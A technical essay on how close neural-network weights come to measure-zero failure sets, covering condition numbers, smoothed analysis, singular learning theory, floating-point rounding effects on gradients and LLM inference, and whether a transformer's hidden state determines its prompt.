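The region around a null set has volume even though the set itself has none. Training can bring weights very close to a null set, and computers round every number, so the volume that matters for a real network is the volume near the exceptional set. A network's distance to failure is the distance from its weights to the nearest exceptional weights. The neighbourhood volume for a distance δ is the probability that a randomly drawn network has a distance to failure of at most δ.

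If the tanh neuron's weight w is drawn from a standard Gaussian, it has about a 0.8% chance of lying within 0.01 of the exceptional weight 0. This is more informative than knowing only that w is nonzero with probability one.

A network whose weights are a small distance from failure also has a small margin in its outputs, because the outputs change continuously with the weights. But a large distance to failure doesn't guarantee a large margin. The GELU neuron at w = −10 is far from its exceptional weights and still has a tiny margin.

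### The codimension estimate

Suppose the exceptional set is flat and weights must satisfy c independent equations to lie in it, so its codimension is c. Rotate the axes so that the equations become w₁ = 0, …, w_c = 0. The distance to the set is then the length of the vector (w₁, …, w_c), and the other weights don't matter. If these c coordinates are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, their joint density near zero is proportional to 1/σ^c, and a ball of radius δ in c dimensions has volume proportional to δ^c. The chance of coming within δ of the set is therefore about

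constant × (δ/σ)^c.

For δ = 0.01σ, the chance is about 0.008 when c = 1, 0.00005 when c = 2, and 3 × 10^−24 when c = 10. If there are N such sets, the chance is at most N times as large.

Two embedding vectors are more likely to nearly coincide somewhere in a vocabulary when there are more pairs, and less likely when each vector has more coordinates. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 items, and so about 1.25 billion pairs, and the coordinates of the embeddings are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. With one coordinate per embedding, the closest pair is typically about 10^−9 σ apart. With two coordinates, it is about 5 × 10^−5 σ apart, and with 768 coordinates about 33σ. A theorem about almost all weights does not distinguish these cases, since two embeddings coincide with probability zero in each.

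The usual proof combines all the conditions for failure into one equation, but the codimension of the exceptional set is still the number of separate conditions, so near-failures can be rarer than the single equation suggests.

Exceptional sets are usually curved. Lotz (2012), in *On the volume of tubular neighborhoods of real algebraic varieties*, considers a point drawn uniformly from a ball and a smooth set of finite size defined by polynomials. For small δ, the chance that the point lies within δ of the set is proportional to δ^c times the set's length, area or higher-dimensional volume, where c is the set's codimension. The size of the set therefore replaces the number of ways to fail in the estimate.

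The degree D of the polynomials limits this size, because a straight line crosses a surface of degree D at most D times unless it lies inside it. Basu and Lerario (2021), in *Hausdorff approximations and volume of tubes of singular algebraic sets*, use this to prove a bound that also covers sets with corners and crossings. For p weights drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R, the chance of coming within δ is at most

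4e(4pDδ/R)^c,

provided δ is small enough. The bound grows only polynomially with p when c is fixed, but p is very large in modern networks. With a billion weights, D = 10 and c = 1, the bound is below 1 only if δ is less than about 7 × 10^−8 times the typical size of a single weight. At larger distances, it doesn't rule out that nearly all weights are close to failure.

A polynomial's degree limits how often its zero set can cross a line, but most networks are not polynomials in their weights, and analytic functions in general have no such limit. For example, the neuron sin(wx) gives the same output for the inputs 0 and 1,000 when sin(1000w) = 0, which happens at every multiple of π/1000. These exceptional weights form a null set of codimension 1, yet every weight is within 0.0016 of one.

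Correlations between weights can also make the simple estimate badly wrong. Suppose failure means w₁ = w₂, and both weights are standard Gaussians. If they are independent, they lie within 0.01 of each other with probability about 0.006. If their correlation is 0.9999, the probability is about 0.52. Each weight still has a standard deviation of 1, but their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.014. The estimate must therefore use the spread in the direction of the set as σ. Training can reduce this spread, as it does when neurons merge.

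### Matrices that are invertible but barely

Matrices are the best-understood case because the distance to the exceptional set has a simple formula. A layer that multiplies its input by a square matrix A is injective if and only if A is invertible, so the exceptional set is the set of singular matrices, which have determinant zero. The smallest singular value of A is the smallest length that A gives to any vector of length 1, so it is the smallest factor by which the layer can scale the difference between two inputs. It also equals the distance from A to the nearest singular matrix.

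The condition number of a matrix A, its largest singular value divided by its smallest, measures how strongly small errors can affect the solution of Ax = b. For example, the equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2 have the solution (2, 0), but changing the second right-hand side to 2.0001 moves the solution to (1, 1). The matrix for these equations has a condition number of about 40,000, so a calculation can lose four or five decimal digits of accuracy. In *The probability that a small perturbation of a numerical analysis problem is difficult*, Bürgisser, Cucker and Lotz use a more general version, which divides the size of the input by its distance to the set of inputs where the problem breaks down.

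The determinant is a poor measure of how close a matrix is to being singular. A diagonal matrix with 100 diagonal entries of 0.1 has determinant 10^−100, but its condition number is 1, the lowest possible value.

Now let all the entries of an n × n matrix be independent standard Gaussians. The matrix is singular with probability zero for every n, but its smallest singular value is typically of order 1/√n, or about 0.1 for n = 100 and 0.01 for n = 10,000. Von Neumann and Smale conjectured this and Edelman proved it in 1988, according to *Invertibility of random matrices*. The largest singular value is about 2√n, so the condition number grows in proportion to n. Engineers usually scale initial weights by 1/√n, which shrinks all singular values by the same factor and leaves the condition number unchanged.

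The factor √n comes from an argument by Sankar, Spielman and Teng in *Smoothed Analysis of the Condition Numbers and Growth Factors of Matrices*. The last n − 1 rows of the matrix A span a hyperplane. The first row's distance from this hyperplane is the absolute value of a standard Gaussian, so it is below r with probability at most about 0.8r. When v is the first coordinate vector, the solution of Ax = v has length one over this distance. By symmetry, the length has the same distribution for any fixed v of length 1, so the solution is rarely much longer than 1. The worst v of length 1 gives a solution whose length is one over the smallest singular value of A. A random v of length 1 has an overlap of about 1/√n with the worst one, so its solution is at least about 1/√n times as long. The worst solution is therefore rarely much longer than √n, and the smallest singular value is rarely much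 below 1/√n.

Tao and Vu (2008), in *Smooth analysis of the condition number and the least singular value*, state the resulting bound on the smallest singular value, which is below t with probability less than √n·t. The bound is proportional to t, as expected from the estimate for codimension 1, and the factor √n accounts for the many ways a large matrix can become singular.

If a matrix has more columns than rows, its rows are less likely to be nearly dependent. The rows of an m × n matrix are dependent only if one row lies in the span of the other m − 1, which takes n − m + 1 equations. *Condition Numbers of Gaussian Random Matrices* proves that the probability of a condition number above x falls as x^−(n − m + 1) for large x. By its upper bound, a 100 × 100 Gaussian matrix has a condition number above 10,000 with probability less than 3%. For a 100 × 109 matrix, the probability of a condition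 number above even 1,090 is below 10^−12. *Random matrices* (2009) notes that when the number of columns exceeds the number of rows by a fixed proportion, the smallest singular value grows like √n instead of shrinking.

### Adding noise to arbitrary weights

A trained matrix isn't a random Gaussian one, and Edelman warned against thinking of random matrices as typical matrices. Spielman and Teng proposed smoothed analysis to address this. Worst-case analysis uses the worst input, and average-case analysis uses a random one. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses any input, small random noise is added to it, and the theorem must hold with high probability for every input the adversary could choose.

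Sankar and colleagues prove that if you add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the entries of any n × n matrix, even a singular one, the smallest singular value of the result is at most t with probability at most 2.35√n·t/σ. For example, with n = 1,000 and σ = 0.01, it is below 10^−6 with probability less than 0.8%. The proof works for any starting matrix because a Gaussian with standard deviation σ has a density of at most 0.4/σ everywhere. Wherever the first row starts, the noise is therefore unlikely to move it very close to the hyperplane spanned by the other rows.

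Bürgisser and colleagues extend this approach to every problem whose failures lie in the zero set of polynomials. Their bound on the average loss of precision depends only on the logarithms of the dimension, the degree and the noise level. General bounds like this can be loose. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with relative noise of 0.001, their bound allows an average loss of about 26 decimal digits, while the bound specific to matrices implies about 8.

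A smoothed theorem about networks would be much more useful than one about almost all weights, since it would not require trained weights to resemble random draws. It would still require noise that pushes the weights away from the exceptional set. The noise in SGD doesn't always do this, since it can drive neurons to vanish or merge. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the weights after training does meet the condition, but it reduces accuracy somewhat.

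Tao and Vu show that the bound for Gaussian noise fails when the noise instead adds 1 or −1 at random to each entry. In their example, the first row of the original matrix is zero, and every other row has a large number L in the last column and in one other column, which is different for each row. These other rows all send the vector (1, …, 1, −1) to zero, and after the noise they still send some nearby vector to zero. The first row now contains only random signs, which for n = 100 cancel exactly on (1, …, 1, −1) with probability about 8%. When they cancel, the smallest singular value is at most of order n/L, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. With Gaussian noise, the probability of such a small value would also shrink towards zero. Tao and Vu also prove that, for very general noise including random signs, the noisy matrix is well-conditioned with high probability if the size of the original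 matrix is at most some fixed power of n, though the guarantee weakens as the original matrix gets larger.

### The price of a stable version

Some properties that hold exactly for almost all weights need a larger design to hold with a useful margin. Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a vector from few measurements, gives a clear example. A vector with n coordinates is k-sparse if at most k of them are nonzero, and a matrix A with m rows takes m linear measurements of it. How large must m be to tell all k-sparse vectors apart?

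For almost all matrices A, 2k measurements are enough to distinguish all k-sparse vectors. The difference of two k-sparse vectors has at most 2k nonzero coordinates, so if two different vectors gave the same measurements, some 2k columns of A would be linearly dependent and form a singular square matrix. For each choice of columns, this happens only for a null set of matrices, and there are finitely many choices. Fewer than 2k measurements never suffice, because any 2k columns would then be dependent, and one could split the dependence into two different k-sparse vectors with equal measurements.

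Let n be a million and k be 100, so that 200 Gaussian measurements separate all the sparse vectors. Any 199 columns of A span a hyperplane in 200-dimensional space. About a million columns remain, and the nearest is typically about a millionth away from it. There are also more than 10^800 ways to choose the 199 columns. Some pairs of very different sparse vectors therefore have almost the same measurements, and a tiny measurement error can lead to a completely wrong answer.

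Stable recovery requires the recovered vector's error to be at most a constant times the distance from the true vector to the nearest k-sparse one. Foucart, Pajor and colleagues (2010), in *The Gelfand widths of ℓp-balls for 0 < p ≤ 1*, show that this takes on the order of k log(n/k) measurements, and that random Gaussian matrices achieve stable recovery with that many with high probability. In the example, k log(n/k) is about 920, and the number of measurements required is some constant multiple of that.

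*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) explains the extra logarithm with a packing argument. It starts with many k-sparse vectors of zeros and ones that differ pairwise in at least k places, each surrounded by a small ball of possible noise. If the images of two balls under the measurement map overlapped, the recovery method would have to give one answer close to two distant vectors, which is impossible. So the images are disjoint, and they all fit inside the image of one larger ball. With m measurements, the larger image has at most C^m times the volume of a small one, for some constant C, so there can be at most C^m vectors. Since the logarithm of the number of vectors is of order k log(n/k), m must be at least of that order.

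The logarithm isn't always necessary, however. As Do Ba and colleagues also show, a number of measurements proportional to k is enough for these zero-and-one vectors if the noise is drawn uniformly from the ball, because random noise rarely points in a harmful direction. Whether a design needs the larger number depends on whether its users expect accidental errors or an adversary, and on how varied their vectors are.

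### Singular points and the volume around them

The neighbourhoods so far have consisted of weights within a given distance of a null set. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures nearness by the loss instead. The relevant quantity is the volume of the set of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, which depends on singular points that a genericity argument would discard.

We can compare three losses for two weights between −1 and 1. The third is approximately the loss of the neuron w₂tanh(w₁x) when it should output 0 for the input 1.

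| Loss | Where it is zero | Area with loss at most ε | Area at ε = 10^−6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w₁² + w₂² | One point | πε | 0.000003 |
| w₁² | One line | 4√ε | 0.004 |
| w₁²w₂² | Two crossing lines | 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 0.032 |

For the last loss, a given w₁ allows values of w₂ up to √ε/|w₁| in size, and integrating this range over w₁ gives the logarithm. At ε = 10^−6, the region around two lines that didn't cross would have an area of only about 0.008, and the crossing accounts for the rest. The square around the crossing point where both weights are between −0.1 and 0.1 covers 1% of the weights but contains 42% of those with a loss of at most 10^−6. For ε = 10^−12 its share is 69%, and the share tends to 100% as ε shrinks, even though the crossing point has measure zero within the lines themselves.

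Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, give the general formula. For small ε, the volume is approximately

cε^λ(log(1/ε))^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called its multiplicity, and c here is a positive constant. In the table, λ is 1, ½ and ½, and m is 1, 1 and 2. If the minima form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it, a loss of ε corresponds to a distance of order √ε, so λ is half the codimension and the formula agrees with the codimension estimate. At singular points, λ can be smaller. The traditional formula, which estimates the volume from the second derivatives of the loss, then fails because the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives is zero.

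Hitchcock and Hoogland also report that, with enough data, λ determines to leading order the regions where a Bayesian learner's probability concentrates. For most networks, researchers can only estimate λ, by sampling weights near a minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five sampling methods on networks without activation functions, for which λ can be calculated exactly. These networks had up to about 100 million weights. Although no theorem guarantees that the methods converge, they recovered useful information about the local geometry, and one method represented it best.

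One reasonable objection to using λ for real networks is that it describes the limit as ε goes to zero, while a real network has finite data and finitely many possible weights. Take the loss w₁²w₂² + 10^−8(w₁² + w₂²). Its only minimum is an ordinary bowl, so λ = 1. But at ε = 10^−6, the area where the loss is below ε is almost the same as for w₁²w₂², and the bowl shape only becomes visible when ε is around 10^−16 or less. A term too small to matter can therefore change λ. On this view, one should instead count the stored weight settings with a loss below some realistic ε.

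Counting works in a small example. If both weights are multiples of 0.001 between −1 and 1, there are about four million pairs. At ε = 10^−6, the loss w₁² + w₂² is at most ε for 5 pairs, and the loss w₁²w₂² is at most ε for 32,277. Those 32,277 are 0.81% of all pairs, and the corresponding region is 0.79% of the area, so the continuous calculation approximates the count well. The approximation fails when ε is very small. For any ε below 10^−12, the only pairs left for w₁²w₂² are the 4,001 that lie exactly on the two lines.

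Defenders of the continuous theory can reply that nobody can count the settings of a large network, and that the count would depend on the number format. Floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, so a plain count would favour small weights. Defenders can also avoid the limit by measuring how the volume changes over a realistic range of ε. I think this is the better way to use the theory, because it keeps the insight about singular points without relying on an exponent that may apply only at irrelevant scales.

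### Volumes around trained networks

The probability that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for Pythia 31M is the volume of a region of finite size around the trained weights. The region contains every setting of the weights that can be reached from the trained ones in a straight line without changing the network's predictions by more than a set amount. To estimate its volume, they pick random directions and search along each one for the distance r at which the predictions have changed by that amount. In n dimensions, each direction contributes to the estimate roughly in proportion to r^n.

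This power makes the volume hard to estimate. One of Scherlis and Belrose's networks, an image classifier, has 3.4 million weights. If one direction allows a step 1% longer than another, it adds about 10^14,700 times as much to the estimate. A few very long directions can hold nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost certainly misses them, so the plain estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling flat directions more often, using information that the Adam optimizer already collects during training. Because the estimates are very rarely much too large, Scherlis and Belrose treat a larger estimate as more accurate, but they don't know how far their best estimates are from the true volume.

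Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. The local volume of Pythia 31M shrank during training. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. Its local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained classifier, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

Scherlis and Belrose also varied ε, the permitted change in predictions. For Pythia, the volume scaled roughly as ε^(n/2), as it would around an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, whereas studies of the learning coefficient find exponents below n/2. They suggest that the difference arises because they measure changes in predictions rather than in the loss, or because the Gaussian distribution cuts off flat directions.

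The sampling method may also contribute. For the loss w₁² in the table, the true area is proportional to √ε. But the permitted distance is proportional to √ε along every ray from the origin that doesn't exactly follow the line of minima, so a finite sample of rays gives an area proportional to ε once ε is small. This exponent of 1 equals n/2 for two weights, even though the minima form a line. The measured exponent for Pythia is therefore weak evidence that there are no such flat directions near its weights.

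## What changes when numbers are stored with finite precision

A computer stores each weight with a fixed number of bits, so a network has only finitely many possible weight settings. A finite set has measure zero, so a property that holds for almost all real weights could in principle fail for every network anyone has ever stored. Ruling this out requires counting storable weight settings rather than measuring volume.

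### Floating-point numbers

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which, like scientific notation, have a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. With three decimal digits, for example, the computer has to round 4,560 + 12.3 from 4,572.3 to 4,570. Real formats use binary digits. The largest relative error from one rounding, usually written u, is about 10^−16 for 64-bit numbers, 6 × 10^−8 for 32-bit numbers and 0.0005 for the standard 16-bit format. Many language models use a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has a wider range but a larger u of about 0.004.

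A distribution over finitely many settings has no density, so Premise 2 is strictly false for every stored network. This can be harmless, because counting settings often gives nearly the same answer as measuring volume. Derivatives are an extreme example of the two answers differing.

Training software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to a program one operation at a time. Backpropagation is the version used for neural networks. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so the software has to assign one, and the main libraries use 0. This can make the computed derivative of a program wrong. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation gives 0 at x = 0. Mathematicians have proved that for a large class of programs such errors occur only on a set of measure zero.

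That null set can contain every number the computer can store, as Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) show in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. Here is a slight variant of their example:

f(x) = x + 2 Σ [ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x) − (x − c)],

where the sum runs over all storable numbers c. Each bracket is zero for every x, so f(x) = x and the true derivative is 1. But when x equals one of the numbers c, automatic differentiation gives −1 for that bracket and 0 for the others, so the computed derivative is 1 − 2 = −1. It has the wrong sign at every storable number, even though it is correct for almost all real numbers.

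Ordinary rounding can enlarge an exceptional set. With 32-bit outputs, the neuron tanh(wx) gives the inputs 1 and 2 the same output not only at w = 0 but also whenever w is larger than about 9 in absolute value, because both outputs then round to 1, or to −1 if w is negative. Roughly 49% of all 32-bit numbers are that large, so the neuron fails to distinguish the two inputs for almost half of its storable weights. Yet if w comes from a standard Gaussian, the probability of such a large weight is only about 2 × 10^−19. Counting bad settings is therefore informative only if we weight each one by its probability.

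### A null set that training hits

The value that software assigns to ReLU's derivative at 0 matters only if some neuron's input is exactly 0. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021) start from two theorems which imply that this value, s, should make no difference. The first is that the set of weights where s affects the gradient has measure zero. The second is that if SGD's initial weights are drawn uniformly from a cube and its step size uniformly from an interval, then with probability one, every choice of s leads to the same weights at every step.

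To test this, they trained a network with hidden layers of 2,000 and 128 neurons on the MNIST digits, once with s = 0 and once with s = 1. Both runs used 32-bit numbers and the same initial weights, batches and randomly drawn step size. The two runs' weights stayed bit-for-bit identical until iteration 65, when the sum of their absolute differences jumped to more than one. A repeat of the s = 0 run matched the original throughout, which rules out other sources of variation.

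In each batch, the smallest absolute input to any neuron in the first hidden layer was usually between 10^−8 and 10^−6, but at iteration 65 it was exactly 0. With 64-bit numbers, the two runs stayed identical for many passes through the data.

Bertoin and colleagues then measured how common this is. They drew 1,000 random weight settings for a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and ran each one on the whole MNIST training set. They counted a setting as affected if s = 0 and s = 1 gave different gradients on at least one batch. The margin of error was five percentage points.

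| Precision | Settings affected | Exact zeros expected per setting (rough estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 100% | 20,000 |
| 32 bits | 40% | 3 |
| 64 bits | 0% | 0.000000005 |

The last column, which is not from their paper, applies the codimension estimate with the rounding error u as the distance. For a given image, a neuron's input is exactly 0 only if the weights satisfy one equation, so the codimension is 1. The input is a sum of terms of ordinary size, and rounding these terms leaves the sum on a grid with a spacing of about u, so the chance that it is exactly 0 is roughly u. With 768 hidden neurons and 60,000 images, there are about 4.6 × 10^7 inputs that could be 0.

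The estimate explains the pattern but not the precise numbers. At 32 bits, an average of three independent zeros per setting would affect about 95% of settings, whereas the observed 40% corresponds to an average of about 0.5. At 16 bits, the estimate may be much too high, because GPUs, the chips that run most networks, often add 16-bit numbers with 32-bit intermediate results, but even an average of five zeros would affect more than 99% of settings. The paper also gives the share of batches affected, which could have been a further test, but its 32-bit figure of 0.0002% can't be right. If 40% of settings have at least one affected batch, the share must be at least 0.0007%, even with one image per batch.

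Other results in the paper support the estimate. At 16 and 32 bits, the share of affected settings grew with the number of images, layer width and the number of layers, but batch size made no significant difference. During training, the number of exact zeros was roughly proportional to the number of ReLU evaluations, regardless of architecture.

If that is right, 64-bit numbers make exact zeros rarer but don't eliminate them. A language model with a million ReLU neurons that trains on 10^13 tokens evaluates ReLU 10^19 times, which would produce about a thousand exact zeros even at 64 bits. If a failure required two independent equations to hold at once, the 4.6 × 10^7 chances in the MNIST experiment would produce about 11 failures at 16 bits and practically none at 32.

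### Effects on accuracy

In some networks, the choice of s had large effects. Bertoin and colleagues trained the image classifier VGG11 on CIFAR-10 with 32-bit numbers, using ten random initializations for each value of s. Accuracy was highest near s = 0. When s was more than about 0.1 from 0, accuracy fell and the training loss jumped suddenly. ResNet-18 was almost impossible to train with s above 0.2. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, ResNet-50 reached about 75% accuracy with s = 0, but 63% and 55% in two runs with s = 1.

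Precision explains much of this. VGG11 did about as well with s = 1 at 64 bits as with s = 0 at 32 bits. At 16 bits with s = 1, it failed to train at all. Precision made hardly any difference when s was 0, which is the default, so people who use that setting have little to worry about.

How often exact zeros occur doesn't determine how much harm they do. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over the batch, made affected weight settings more common at 32 bits but removed the effect of s on VGG11's accuracy. The Adam optimizer also reduced this effect.

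### Counting the bad settings

Lee and colleagues prove a bound by counting storable weights directly. Let M be the set of numbers that the format can represent and |M| its size. A network with W weights and biases has |M|^W possible settings. Let n be the total number of corners in its activation functions. Each ReLU neuron contributes one, and each neuron with a smooth activation contributes none.

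Suppose every neuron has its own bias, and consider the network's output on one fixed input as a function of its weights. Lee and colleagues prove that automatic differentiation is correct wherever this function has a derivative, for real weights as well as storable ones. They also prove that the share of storable settings where it has no derivative is at most

n/|M|.

The bound comes from counting the settings that put some neuron's input exactly on a corner, since the derivative can fail to exist only at those settings. With every other weight and bias fixed, a neuron's input is a constant plus its own bias, so at most one value of that bias puts the input on a given corner. Each corner therefore accounts for at most |M|^(W−1) of the |M|^W settings, a share of 1/|M|, and adding up the shares for all the corners gives the bound. Lee and colleagues also construct networks that reach at least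 half of this bound, so no general bound could be much tighter.

For k inputs, the bound is k times as large. Here is its value for the network with 768 ReLU neurons:

| Format | Numbers available | Bound for one image | Bound for 60,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 0.00002% | 1.1% |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 1.2% | none (above 100%) |
| 8 bits | 256 | none (above 100%) | none (above 100%) |

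At 32 bits, the bound for the full training set is 1.1%, but the experiment found 40%. The two results are compatible because, as Lee and colleagues point out, their theorem assumes that the computer stores the weights with finite precision but calculates without rounding. In practice, the computer also rounds during the calculation, which can turn a tiny neuron input into an exact 0.

The theorem also counts all storable settings equally, which is unrealistic. About a quarter of all 32-bit floating-point numbers are larger than 10^19 in absolute value, and no useful network has a quarter of its weights in that range. The proof can be adapted to a more realistic distribution if the neuron's bias is independent of the other weights. The factor 1/|M| then becomes the probability of the bias's most likely value. If engineers initialize all biases to 0, that probability is 1, and the argument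 gives no guarantee for the initial network.

Convolutional layers share each bias across many positions, so they don't satisfy the assumption that every neuron has its own bias. Lee and colleagues prove similar bounds for fully connected and convolutional layers without biases. In networks with such layers, however, automatic differentiation can be wrong even where a derivative exists, for example for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at 0. Their results may not apply to networks with connections that bypass a ReLU.

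If every neuron has its own bias and s is 0 or 1, automatic differentiation gives a limit of correct derivatives at nearby weights, even at weights where there is no derivative. This guarantee is the same for both values of s, so the theorem doesn't explain why s = 1 made training so much worse.

### How far rounding moves a network

For many properties, the danger is rounding error that accumulates over a whole calculation, rather than landing exactly on a corner. In *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) prove that the computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights, so rounding errors can be compared with distances in weight space.

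The following table shows how much each weight in a layer with n inputs may have to change, relative to its size, to account for the rounding. It gives only the leading terms and omits the activation function and a modest constant that depends on the desired confidence. The percentages are for n = 4,096.

| Assumptions | Relative change | 32 bits | 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | nu | 0.02% | no guarantee |
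| Rounding errors are random with mean zero | √n·u | 0.0004% | 3% |
| The weights are also random with mean zero | about 2.5u | 0.00002% | 0.1% |

The worst-case bound grows with n because every error could have the same sign. If the errors are random, many of them cancel, and their sum grows only like √n. If the weights also have mean zero, the partial sums stay small, so each rounding adds less error.

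The bound in the last row treats the weights as independent random draws, which trained weights are not. Beuzeville and colleagues tested it by training a fully connected and a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and comparing 32-bit with 64-bit results on ten test images throughout training. For the fully connected network, this bound described the measured errors much better than the other two, which were too pessimistic. So a random model of the weights can be accurate enough to predict rounding error, even though it fails badly for other purposes.

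Activation functions can make the bounds much worse. At an input of 10, tanh is so flat that a rounding error in its output may correspond to a change of more than 100% in its input. For the same reason, the tanh neuron with inputs 1 and 2 gives the same rounded output for both.

Rounding errors in effect change the weights slightly, and differently for each input, so the computer runs a slightly different network on each input. Two different networks can give the same output for two different inputs even if each network is injective. A network can therefore lose injectivity on a computer even if its distance to failure is larger than these changes. Two computed outputs are certain to differ if the exact outputs are further apart than the sum of their errors. Each error is at most roughly the change in the weights times the network's condition number. In the experiments, the convolutional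 network's condition number was about ten times that of the fully connected one.

Formats with few bits add another limit: if there are fewer possible hidden states than prompts, some prompts must share one.

### One prompt, many outputs

So far we have assumed that each input has one computed output, but a deployed language model can compute different outputs for the same input. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which the terms are added. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

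A language model can give different answers to the same request even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this with the model Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

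Each user's result depends on how busy the server is, because the server processes several users' requests together and the size of the batch determines how the GPU splits up its sums. A common explanation for the variation is that a GPU's parallel operations finish in random order, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause here, since repeating the same calculation on the same batch gives identical bits.

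Rounding differences are tiny at first, but greedy decoding can amplify them. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one is chosen, and the model then generates the rest of its output from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The outputs varied between combinations, but considerably less with 32-bit numbers. The problem was worst for reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and change the measured accuracy.

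A deployed model's output can depend on the batch size and the hardware as well as the prompt, so the model may not be a single function from prompts to outputs. A theorem about the exact network still describes the ideal function that these calculations approximate, but applying it to the deployed model requires a margin larger than the variation between runs. For example, the same prompt may produce a slightly different hidden state on another run, so an exact match with a stored copy isn't a reliable way to recognize the prompt.

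Always adding the numbers in the same order can remove the dependence on batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the method increased the time needed to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. Even then, the results can change with different hardware, software or number formats. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a correction that takes little compute and brings outputs at different precisions closer together, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be identical.

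## Whether a language model's hidden state determines its prompt

A language model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the last position of its prompt. Under the assumptions of a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, that state almost surely identifies the whole prompt if the arithmetic is exact. With finite precision, some long prompts must share a state, because there are more possible prompts than states. Even when every prompt has its own state, the states may be too close to tell apart, recovering the prompt may take too much computation, or the model may not use the differences between states.

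### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem appeared in October 2025 and in the proceedings of the ICLR conference in 2026. It concerns transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in nearly all current language models. Nikolaou and colleagues assume that:

- the vocabulary is finite and prompts have a maximum length;
- embeddings have at least four coordinates, and every layer has at least one attention head;
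- the activation function is analytic;
- the model has a learned vector for each position, which it adds to the token's embedding;
- the initial weights come from a distribution with a density, and training consists of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

If a model's initial parameters are drawn from a distribution with a density, then with probability one, any two different prompts have different final-layer states at their last positions. The parameters' distribution still has a density after gradient steps, so the proof only has to find, for each pair of prompts, one parameter setting that gives them different states.

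If two prompts differ in length or in their last token, a simple witness sets all weights inside the layers to zero. The layers then add nothing to their input, so the final state is the last token's embedding plus its position vector. One can choose the embeddings and position vectors so that this sum differs between the two prompts.

Prompts that end alike, such as "the cat sat" and "the dog sat", need attention to carry the difference to the last position. Choose three perpendicular directions e, p and q. "Cat" and "sat" get the embedding e, and all other words get zero. The second position gets the vector p and the third gets q, so the second position holds e + p in the first prompt and only p in the other. One attention head at the last position searches for p, so nearly all its attention goes to the second position, and it copies the part along e. It copies a lot for "cat" and almost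 nothing for "dog", and the later layers pass the difference on unchanged. (Four coordinates are necessary because e, p and q must also be perpendicular to the vector (1, …, 1), which layer normalisation removes.)

The assumption about position vectors matters because most recent models don't satisfy it. GPT-2 has learned position vectors, but Llama, Mistral, Qwen and most other recent models use rotary encodings, which only affect how strongly positions attend to each other. Suppose a prompt consists of a single token repeated n times. Every position starts with the same vector, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so attention gives the same result at every position. All positions therefore have the same state after the first layer and, by the same argument, after every later layer. The final state doesn't depend on n, whatever the weights are, so the exceptional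 set for these prompts is the whole weight space.

Von Strauss allows for this possibility by proving that, at each layer, either almost all weights give an injective map or none do. Llama models normally receive a start-of-text token before every prompt, which removes the problem with repeated tokens. Attention then mixes the start token's vector with the repeated token's vector, in proportions that depend on the number of repeats. But a proof for rotary encodings still needs new witnesses for prompts of different lengths.

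Nikolaou and colleagues also surveyed 18 well-known models, found that all of them use analytic activation functions, and concluded that the theorem covers them. But the theorem has other requirements. Seven of the 18, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to the few subnetworks with the highest scores. A tiny change in the weights can send a token to a different subnetwork and make the output jump, so the output isn't an analytic function of the weights. The theorem may well extend to these models, but as with ReLU, somebody would have to check every piece of the function.

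### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed collection called The Pile, and compared the last-position states of all 5 billion pairs in each model. No pair collided in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last layer.

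The paper describes these distances as well above its collision threshold of 10^−6. That threshold is suitable for detecting exact collisions but far too low for judging whether 16-bit arithmetic can keep two states apart. Rounding a state with norm 100 to bfloat16 can move it by up to 0.4, so a distance of 0.6 would not be much larger than the rounding error.

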